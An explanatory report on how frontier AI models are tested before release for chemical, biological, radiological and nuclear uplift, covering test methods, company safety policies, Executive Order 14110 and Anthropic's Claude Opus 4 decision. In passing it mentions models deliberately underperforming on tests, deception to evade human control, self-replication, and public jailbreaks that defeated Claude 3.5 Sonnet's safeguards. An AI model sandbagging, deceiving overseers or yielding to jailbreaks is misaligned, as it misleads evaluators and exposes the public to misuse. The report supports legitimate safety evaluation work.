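# Testing frontier AI models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift before release: company practice, the EU AI Act and US executive orders

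## What CBRN uplift is and how a test can hold back a release

Before they release a new AI model, the leading developers test whether it would help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The tests cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers run most of the tests themselves, sometimes with help from government institutes or outside specialists. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, lists six companies that had by then published a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A safety framework sets out in advance what the company will do if a model turns out to have dangerous abilities.

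The tests measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the other resources they would have had. A model that produces alarming facts gives no uplift if the same person could have found those facts with a search engine.

### Uplift and its baseline

The baseline is what people achieve without the model, usually with ordinary internet access. Suppose 200 volunteers with little training attempt a harmless laboratory task. Of the 100 who have only the internet, 4 succeed. Of the 100 who have the internet and the model, 12 succeed. The result can be reported as a ratio (people with the model were three times as likely to succeed) or as a difference (the success rate rose by 8 percentage points). Both are correct, but they can give different impressions of the model's effect. If 40 and 48 people had succeeded instead, the difference would still be 8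 points but the ratio would be only 1.2. With groups this small, the gap could also be due to chance. If the model made no difference, the probability of a gap at least as wide as 4 against 12 would be about one in fifteen, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts.

Published results are often ratios. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported a finding by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology procedure with AI models than with the internet alone. Readers also need the two underlying rates, because a fivefold rise could be from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%.

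Companies have also chosen different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) collected their definitions as of May 2025. Anthropic compared the model's users with people who had the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with people who had the tools of 2021, and Amazon with people who had whatever research and tools were publicly available at the time of the test. With a moving baseline like Amazon's, each new model can appear to add little because public tools, including older AI models, are also improving, even as an untrained person's absolute ability keeps rising. A fixed year avoids this problem but becomes less realistic as people gain access to newer tools. The Forum called the choice an open question.

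### Why biology gets most of the testing

The four domains do not get equal attention. In 2025, uplift for low-skilled people trying to develop biological weapons was the only thing the Forum's members fully agreed was important to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that chemical risks have had less testing than biological ones.

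Biological weapons are a sensible place to look for uplift. A pathogen reproduces, so the harm may be out of proportion to the amount someone made, and in the worst case it spreads as an epidemic. Most of the relevant knowledge is in the open literature because medicine needs it, but an untrained person lacks practical judgment in the laboratory. An AI assistant might plausibly supply some of that judgment.

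Chemical weapons do not multiply, and harm grows with quantity, so an attacker must produce them at scale. International and national rules control many of the starting materials. For a radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, the main obstacle is getting the material, which governments license and track. Nuclear weapons need fissile material that states produce and guard, and governments classify much of the design knowledge. This secrecy also hinders testing, because company staff without security clearances cannot write a realistic question about weapon design or tell whether the answer is right.

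The law hampers uplift research in biology and chemistry as well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers risk inadvertently breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons if they run or publish a study of whether AI helps people develop weapons.

### Four kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum's December 2024 taxonomy of biological tests separates benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. It includes tasks for AI agents under benchmarks, but the two have since become different enough to treat separately. In the order below, the tests generally become more expensive and more like the real-world misuse people fear.

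A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually marked automatically, that lets a developer compare successive models quickly and repeatably. For example, SecureBio, an outside evaluator, ran several benchmarks on OpenAI's newest flagship model before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical laboratory work, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The score excludes questions the model refused, so, as SecureBio points out, it measures what the model can answer rather than what a customer could get from it with the safeguards on.

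It also doesn't show whether a person could do anything with the answers. According to *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the program of an expert group under the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, a higher knowledge score may be little evidence of higher risk if an attacker is held back by access to materials, hands-on expertise or laboratory capacity. Benchmarks also stop separating the best models once they all score near the top.

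In an agent task, the model gets a goal and tools and works through many steps without human guidance. SecureBio asked the same model to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and in some cases its version beat the published baseline. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes another example from OpenAI's system card, the public report on a model's tests and safeguards. In that example, an outside group, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a laboratory workflow the model could carry out on its own, in simulation and with harmless organisms.

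Such tasks have become more important because models increasingly operate specialized software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) argues that an agent and a biological design tool may together have capabilities that testers would miss if they examined each alone. Novices might run tools that used to require an expert, and experts might get further than before. But mistakes matter less in a simulated laboratory, so success there is weak evidence of success in a real one.

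In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model as an attacker might and judge whether its answers would help. SecureBio's virologists did this by hand. An expert can follow up on a suspicious answer, which a fixed list of questions can't do, so red-teaming is good at finding dangers that nobody anticipated. It is much worse at measuring them. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that a red team can prove that a dangerous capability exists without showing that non-experts in general would do better with the model than without it.

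Only a trial with human participants measures uplift directly. Researchers give some people the model and others the baseline resources, set everyone the same task and compare the results. Such trials are slow and expensive, and each result applies only to the participants, task and model tested, and the model may be out of date by publication. Many trials have also been too small. Gupta and colleagues describe an early trial by the research organization RAND, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without models from the summer of 2023. RAND found no statistically significant difference, but a trial with 15 teams could detect only a very large effect. Most trials also stop at written plans, and testing whether advice turns into hands-on skill requires a laboratory.

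### Elicitation, proxy tasks and ruling out

A low score can come from a weak model or from weak testing. To rule out weak testing, testers try to bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the usual practice. Developers test versions of the model with reduced safety restrictions, because refusals would otherwise hide what it knows, and they check whether it is deliberately underperforming. They also try to match the effort of a realistic adversary, and leave a margin because outsiders often find better ways to use a model within months of its release. NTI mentions that running a model at "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort can change its score, and that evaluators do not always report which they used. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the hidden assumptions in AI testing, warns that poor elicitation yields false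 negatives, in which evaluators wrongly believe that a dangerous capability is absent.

Testers cannot ethically or legally have volunteers build a weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are harmless or partial tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives making pharmaceuticals and growing low-risk bacteria as examples. Proxy results can overstate or understate the danger. Someone may succeed at the harmless task but be unable to build the weapon because it requires a step the task left out. Or, as *Declare and Justify* points out, there may be another route to the dangerous outcome that does not involve the proxy, in which case failure at the proxy is weak evidence of safety.

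Most of the cheaper tests are rule-out tests, meant to show that a model is clearly below a level of concern. If a novice with the model performs far below a PhD-level expert on a skill that an attacker would need, then the need for that skill is still an obstacle. If the model matches the experts, the test cannot rule out concern, but it also does not show whether the model would get a novice to a weapon. According to NTI, a reassuring result counts only if the test was sensitive to the capability in question and the elicitation was adequate.

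The leading models now score too high for tests of this kind to rule out serious risks. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models outperformed PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, protocol writing and laboratory troubleshooting. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, has called for evaluations that can "rule in (not just rule out) serious risks". Until more such evaluations exist, a developer with a strong model mostly has to choose between running an expensive trial and taking precautions without proof that they are needed.

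### From threat scenario to decision

A release gate is a rule that a model may be released only if a test result, or a set of safeguards matched to that result, meets a stated condition. Gupta and colleagues' pre-release trial of a model for Amazon shows the whole sequence.

A test begins with a threat scenario that sets out who the attacker is, what resources they have and what they are trying to do. In Amazon's scenario, the attacker had a little scientific education and no specialist training, and aimed to cause a hundred or more casualties. The nuclear scenario was instead about smuggling material, not building a bomb.

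A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which stricter safeguards or a halt are required. Amazon sets its threshold at expert-level, interactive instruction that gives "material uplift" and would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Other companies write "significant" or "meaningful" instead. The Forum acknowledges in its paper on biosafety thresholds that these words are ambiguous and leave much to each developer's judgment. Gupta and colleagues replaced "material" with numerical criteria. On at least one measure of plan quality, the improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan.

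The trial had 527 participants across the four domains. In each domain, one group wrote a plan using ordinary internet search, another had the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model the next.

Sixty-seven specialists marked the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. In every domain, they rated more of the model's instruction as expert-level than the study's 10% threshold, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. Yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Expert-level instruction did not always produce material uplift, and showing this required a comparison with a baseline rather than a benchmark. The result is also awkward for a field that spends most of its effort on biology. It is tentative, however, because the groups had between 35 and 49 people each, nobody carried out a plan, and the marks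 are experts' estimates of what would have happened.

Deciding from such findings whether a model has reached the threshold takes judgment. The Forum advises relying on several kinds of evidence, because a single evaluation is unlikely to settle the matter, and keeping the people who assess a model separate from those who build it. Comparing results between companies is even harder. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* criticizes the differences in their methods, baselines and reporting formats.

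If the model reaches the threshold, or the developer cannot rule out that it has, the developer turns to safeguards against misuse or theft, such as refusals, input and output filters, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights (its numerical parameters). The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes a separate assessment of these safeguards, which outside parties can support, as they can with capability tests. Amazon trained its model on examples aimed at the weaknesses it had found, updated its content filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. That result is evidence about the model with its safeguards in place. NTI stresses that a good safeguard result does not show that the underlying model lacks the ability.

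SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how quickly this process can move. SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026, and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. In one misuse test, an early version with the separate biological filters switched off had refused only about 2% of requests, while earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. The model had refused throughout when the full safeguards were on, so the fix restored a second layer of protection.

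The decision has three outcomes. The developer can release the model as planned if tests put it below the threshold. It can release the model with added safeguards, which may mean a delay while engineers build and test them. Or it can withhold the model if no available safeguards are good enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with added safeguards in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic said this was a precaution, taken without definitive evidence of danger. Each company judged its own model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate such risks, while US federal testing in 2026 is voluntary.

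### The argument for testing before release

Why do this before release, instead of watching for trouble and responding? The case rests on three claims, and they are not equally secure.

A successful biological attack might kill so many people that even a small rise in its probability is worth a good deal of effort to prevent. Few people dispute this, though some doubt that many would-be attackers exist. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development. That is some evidence that the demand is real, but the case involved scientists, while most company thresholds focus on novices. Anthropic could also intervene only because the models ran on a service it controlled.

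The most contested of the three claims is that the model adds real help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence mixed: one recent trial found substantial help with proxy tasks, while earlier ones found small effects or none. Some experts hold that equipment, regulated materials and the difficulty of the procedures would still stop most novices. This doubt is a reason to test, because developers would not need to if they already knew the answer.

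The argument also depends on a release being hard to undo. This is plainly true of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can also remove the safeguards, which makes the middle outcome, release with added safeguards, far less useful for such models and pushes the choice toward either releasing the model or withholding it. The claim is weaker for a model that the company hosts itself, because the company can tighten the filters or withdraw the model, though it cannot take back advice that users have already received.

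Even if all three claims hold, a gate is worthwhile only if the tests are informative and the delay does not do too much harm. Medicine uses the same knowledge an attacker would need, so safeguards that block a would-be attacker can also hinder a vaccine researcher. It is also unclear whether public release is the right moment to guard. GovAI notes that evaluations have concentrated on standard public deployment and paid less consistent attention to trusted access programs, which can materially change a model's risks.

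The most common objection is that the information is already online. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that much of it is, but adds that AI lets novices find it and fit it to their purpose faster than searching would. A well-designed trial accounts for what is already online by giving the comparison group internet access, so whatever people can find and use there raises both groups' results and isn't counted as uplift. If the objection is right, the ratio of the two groups' results should be about 1 and the difference about 0. That was roughly true in three of Amazon's four domains, but not in the radiological one or in the British virology result.

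A newer version of the objection is harder to answer. If a capable open-weight model is already on the internet, a developer could test a similar model against current public tools, find almost no uplift and correctly conclude that holding it back would keep little from anyone. Measured against the resources available in 2021 or 2023, the same model might show a great deal of uplift. The current baseline is the better guide to what one release adds, while a fixed baseline from an earlier year is the better guide to how far the danger has grown and whether society needs other defenses. But if every developer uses the current baseline, the least careful developer's release can justify the release of similarly dangerous models by all the others.

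## Executive Order 14110: a duty to report test results, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. The order required developers of the largest AI models to report the results of their tests for dangerous abilities to the federal government. It did not require them to run such tests, and it gave no official the power to stop a release because of the results.

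### Which models the order covered

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) is 36 pages long and covers much besides weapons, including visas and workers' rights. Its provisions on testing rely on the term "dual-use foundation model", defined as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, generally without human labels, and useful across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so.

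The first of the order's three examples of such tasks is making it substantially easier for people without expertise to create, obtain or use CBRN weapons. The others are powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control through deception. "Substantially" is as vague as "material" and "significant" in the companies' own frameworks. The definition depended on a model's underlying ability, so a model met it even if its developer released it with protections against dangerous uses.

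Nobody can measure that ability before the model exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in just under 12 days.

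*The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, about 318 times fewer than the general threshold. A biological model would have crossed the lower threshold with a third of GPT-3's operations.

A separate threshold for biology makes sense because a specialized model can be far smaller than a chatbot and still raise biosecurity concerns. But it fits poorly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires at least tens of billions of parameters and usefulness across a wide range of contexts. A model that handles only biological sequences may have far fewer parameters and is hardly useful across a wide range of contexts. Morrison Foerster suggested that any model over either threshold must automatically count as a dual-use foundation model. That would make the two provisions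 consistent, but only by ignoring much of the definition.

The general threshold was deliberately high. An administration official said it would exclude existing models but probably cover the next generation, according to a Time account cited by Morrison Foerster. Almost a year later, the Commerce Department still thought all or virtually all models in use fell below it. The EU later chose a threshold ten times lower for its AI Act.

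### What companies had to report

Companies developing these models, or showing an intent to, had to report their training plans and the security of the training process. They also had to disclose who held the model's weights and how they protected the weights. They had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done in response, such as adding safeguards. The order defined red-teaming as any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, so the term covered more than experts probing a model by hand.

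The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of Commerce, was to write guidance for these tests within 270 days. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects:

- lowering the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
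- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that a model could replicate or spread itself

Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons appear in the definition but not in this list. The wording also let a company that had never looked for a biological risk disclose nothing, even though one that tested thoroughly had a lot to report. Such a duty can even discourage testing, though a company that cares about its reputation has other reasons to test.

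The order attached no consequence to a bad result. It set no capability threshold at which a company had to stop, required no waiting period between report and release, and created no approval process. A company could have reported that its model helped novices toward a biological weapon and released the model the next day without violating the order.

### The Defense Production Act question

An executive order can bind private companies only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act for the reporting duty. This 1950 Korean War law lets the president direct parts of industry for the national defense. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) noted that the order's rules on foreign customers of American cloud services relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

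The order does not name the section of the Defense Production Act it relies on. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) identified section 705 as the likely basis, partly because the order repeats that section's language about "information, reports, or records". Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he considers it necessary to administer the act. Commerce had mostly used this power to survey industries that mattered to defense, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

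Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned whether the act could support the new duty. Some argued that the act was about producing things, not restricting them, and others that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both arguments legally dubious. A duty to report test results restricts companies very little, and the act's definition of national defense extends beyond emergencies to homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

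A more serious difficulty is that section 705 exists to help the government administer the Defense Production Act, which is mainly about whether American industry can supply the country's defense. Whether a chatbot could help a terrorist grow a pathogen is a different question. Commerce tried to connect the two when it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). It argued that makers of military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so the government had to know whether the models were available, reliable and secure. It also argued that the government had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries or non-state actors who might use the models to develop weapons.

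Only that last point gives a defensible reason to ask about biological weapons. Most of the argument treats the government as a future buyer of AI, not as responsible for preventing its misuse. Morrison Foerster left the legal question open. Bullock and colleagues knew of no lawsuit as of July 2024, and the order's revocation six months later removed the duty that opponents might have challenged.

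Even if the government had won in court, it would have gained only a right to information. Bullock and colleagues concluded that a full licensing system for frontier models would almost certainly require new legislation.

### The reporting rule and the Homeland Security report

Commerce began by sending a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to tell the department whenever they trained a new large language model and share the safety results. Bullock and colleagues found that by July the department had published almost nothing more about what it was asking for.

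Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a more specific, permanent rule on September 11, 2024. Each quarter, a company would notify the Bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The Bureau would then send questions about the company's plans, security and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that had reported would have to keep filing until it had nothing new to declare for seven quarters in a row.

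The Bureau expected the rule to cover zero to 15 companies and to require 5,000 hours of work a year in total. If all 15 had to report, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The companies' answers would be confidential.

The proposed rule had a large gap for CBRN purposes because it contained no procedure for models trained mainly on biological sequences, for which the order had set a lower threshold. The Bureau left those models to a separate survey. If the Bureau was right that virtually no model in use exceeded 10^26 operations, the government would at first have learned more from the rule about companies' plans than about the dangers of existing products. Commerce had not made the rule final when Biden left office.

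The order did take one step toward controls on release. It directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to study how people might misuse AI to produce CBRN threats, and to recommend ways to regulate or oversee the training, deployment, publication or use of risky models. The recommendations had to include requirements for safety evaluations. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished its 24-page report in late April 2024 and published it on June 21, according to MeriTalk.

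The office warned that wide access to advanced AI could make attackers better at planning and carrying out CBRN attacks, as Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) reported. It also saw uses for AI in defense. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) noted that attackers still need access to a laboratory, which is an obstacle, but that cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers, might let someone develop parts of a weapon unnoticed. This matters for uplift testing because a model's advice is more dangerous if a novice can pay someone else to do the practical work.

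The report's recommendations built on voluntary pledges that AI companies had already made to the White House, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. They were not binding, and the report did not lead to a requirement that models pass tests before release.

### The joint tests of late 2024

Government testers examined two important models before release, under agreements with the companies rather than under the reporting duty. Commerce had announced a US AI Safety Institute, housed at NIST, two days after Biden signed the order. The order does not mention such an institute, but it assigned NIST much of the work the institute took on. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding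 AI Safety Research*.

It then worked with its British counterpart, also called the AI Safety Institute at the time, to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released its model on October 22 and OpenAI on December 5. Both institutes tested biological abilities, but only the American one published its findings. The published results include nothing on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

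The American testers gave both models five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. They compared the models with PhD-level experts who had answered the same kinds of questions. The experts had used software for the questions on sequences and cloning, so the testers gave the models software tools for those too. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported the Claude results, and a second report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered o1.

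| Subject | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences, with tools | 600 | Slightly better | Weaker, but close |
| Cloning workflows, with tools | 33 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Scientific figures | 181 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Data tables | 244 | Similar | Similar |

These results depended a good deal on how the institute ran the tests. Without the software tools, Claude scored well below the experts on sequences. On the cloning questions, o1 matched the experts when the testers ran it 20 times and took its most frequent answer. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its output, and the testers could only partly work around this. This suggests that a determined user might get more out of the models than the main scores indicate.

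The multiple-choice format probably raised o1's scores. When the testers turned 200 of the sequence questions into open questions, o1 generally scored lower. But many of its wrong answers were off by only one, so the lower scores somewhat understate its ability.

Neither test measured uplift, because no novices took part. The questions were about ordinary research, and the institutes acknowledged in the Claude report that they had not examined knowledge of biological weapons. In the o1 report, the American institute said it was still uncertain how the model's biological abilities would translate into real-world risk, and suggested laboratory studies with human participants as a better guide.

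Claude's refusals also offered little reassurance. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported that publicly known jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, had defeated the built-in ones in most cases.

The institutes shared their initial findings on some of the models' abilities with Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and left the companies to decide what to do about them. Both reports carry a disclaimer that the results "should not be interpreted as an indication" of whether a model is safe or appropriate for release. The institutes published the findings four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's.

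### What lapsed and what survived

Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

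The revocation ended the president's instruction that Commerce collect test results. The definition of a dual-use foundation model and both compute thresholds no longer had legal effect, and the proposed rule was left without the order it was meant to carry out.

The Defense Production Act remained in force, as did the 2012 order that gave Commerce the power to collect information under it. So a president could, in principle, have demanded the same reports again without a new law from Congress, at least until September 2025, when the act's authorization was due to expire.

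The US AI Safety Institute also continued after the order ended. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and kept testing models by agreement with developers. This voluntary testing lasted longer than the compulsory reporting, which a president could end by signing a new order. The institute's 2024 findings stayed public, and NIST updated its summaries of the o1 and Claude tests in February and March 2025.

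### Was the order worth keeping?

The best argument for the order is that companies choose how to test their own models and what to publish. A reporting duty gives the government a chance to learn of a dangerous result before an attacker finds the same ability. Officials could then warn health agencies, have specialists with security clearances examine the result, or press the company to delay release. Confidential reports can also include details that would be reckless to publish in a system card. The government can do all this without the power to block releases, although that power would make the information more useful.

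Opponents objected to the legal method and the policy. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and limited government, argued that the Defense Production Act is for true crises and that using it more broadly puts its legitimate uses at risk. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center, emphasized that Biden had used a Cold War defense law for an order that also addressed discrimination and lost jobs. In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI.

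Bullock and colleagues thought it reasonably likely that the government would later go beyond reporting and use other parts of the same act to oversee AI, possibly including licensing. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to build models just below the reporting thresholds.

The complaint about innovation is weak when applied to the reporting duty. A few hundred hours of paperwork a year is a trivial burden for a company that can train a model using 10^26 operations. The legal objection is stronger, but it is mainly a reason for Congress to pass a reporting law. Such a law could also have required companies to run the tests, which the order failed to do. Revocation removed both the questionable legal basis and the government's right to the information.

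It is harder to say how much the country lost, because the Defense Production Act generally keeps companies' answers confidential. Outsiders cannot tell whether the 2024 survey revealed a danger that officials would otherwise have missed. Trump later saw some need for federal testing. The Congressional Research Service found that his June 2026 order contains some tasks similar to those in Biden's, although it makes the testing voluntary and limits it to cyber capabilities.

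## Claude Opus 4: a release under stricter safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had, because it could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice obtain a CBRN weapon. Under the company's own policy, that uncertainty was enough to require the safeguards, though it had not found that the model could give such help. No American law required the tests or the safeguards, and the duty to report test results had ended four months earlier, when Trump revoked Biden's order.

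### The threshold and the burden of proof

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to match a model's safeguards to its abilities, in September 2023. The version that applied to Opus 4, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), took effect on May 14, 2025. It sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic had released every earlier Claude model under Level 2 (ASL-2) or lower. ASL-2 involves training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and attempts by most non-state attackers, such as criminal and terrorist groups, to steal the weights.

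Two thresholds concerned CBRN weapons. A model reached the lower one, CBRN-3, if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (an undergraduate science degree, for example) to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons", and it then needed ASL-3 safeguards. It reached the higher one, CBRN-4, if it could give substantial uplift to the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require a fourth level of safeguards, which it had not yet specified.

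Under the policy, Anthropic could keep a new model at ASL-2 only if it made a case that the model was sufficiently far below the CBRN-3 threshold. If it could not, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, upgrade the safeguards and check that the model did not need ASL-4. If the upgraded safeguards were not good enough, it had to restrict the model's deployment. In the extreme case, it had to withdraw a model already on the market until the safeguards were ready.

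This was a release gate, but Anthropic operated it alone. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision. Before going ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, but they did not need permission from either.

### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports the results of its tests on Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. Almost all the published CBRN evidence is about biology. The company ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American AI institutes. For radiological and nuclear risks it relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, with which it later built a filter for nuclear questions. Anthropic does not publish those results,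 so outsiders could check its threshold, which covers all four kinds of weapon, only against the evidence on biology.

Anthropic tested several versions of each model from different stages of training, including versions without safety training. Where possible, testers also gave the models search, specialist software and extra reasoning time. Anthropic then gave the decision-makers every version's scores, in case an earlier version had shown an ability that the final one did not.

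The main tests for CBRN-3 gave these results:

| Test | Anthropic's level of concern | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control score, serious from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task for an AI agent | Below 50% rules the model out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
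| Virology questions with images | Average expert score, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Expert level on 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' security screening | Complete success in at least one case | Not reached | Not reached |
| LAB-Bench, four subjects | Human level in all four | Reached in three | Close in three |

Some of these results are not very informative. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts on the virology questions, and Anthropic had released it under ASL-2. Both new models did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the questions about biological weapons, where it had matched or beaten the experts on 18 of them. But people marked those answers by hand, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable.

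The results of the long virology tasks are harder to dismiss. SecureBio, the consulting firm Deloitte and the research company Signature Science helped develop the tasks, each of which required an agent to work through workflow design and laboratory instructions. On the first task, Opus 4 scored above the level that Anthropic counts as positive evidence that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic reported only that the results increased its concern. However, the score was the best of five attempts, and an attacker who can't tell a good answer from a bad one wouldn't know which attempt to use.

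Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a biological weapon, but both models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

### The planning trial

Only one test compared how people performed with and without the model. Anthropic hired outside participants through two contractors and gave them up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 people. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

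The control group scored 25% ± 13 points on average, compared with 42% for participants using Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13 points for those using Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7 had shown a 1.53-fold uplift on the same rubric. Every participant's plan had critical failures.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would mean significant additional risk, and that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, which was within the acceptable limit if the thresholds are taken literally.

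However good the model was, this trial could not have reached the upper level, which Anthropic associated with serious risk. The control group averaged 25%, so a perfect score from every assisted participant would have been an uplift of only 4 times. If "raw uplift" means the gap between the two averages, a gap of 0.8 would have required an average score of 105%.

The lower level mattered more for this decision. An uplift of 2.8 times corresponds to an assisted score of 70%, well within the margin around the Opus 4 group's 63%. The ratio is also sensitive to the control group's score. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been almost 2.9 times. With so few participants, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic judged the result too close to the lower level to rule out the need for ASL-3, which seems right.

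It is much less clear what the result means outside the trial, which, like most others, stopped at written plans. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker stand-in for carrying them out, and that it did not know how uplift in a trial relates to uplift in the real world. It had kept a similar threshold anyway, to be conservative.

### A decision made partly in advance

Anthropic had reasons besides the tests for applying the stricter safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after launching Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary and to start learning how to run them.

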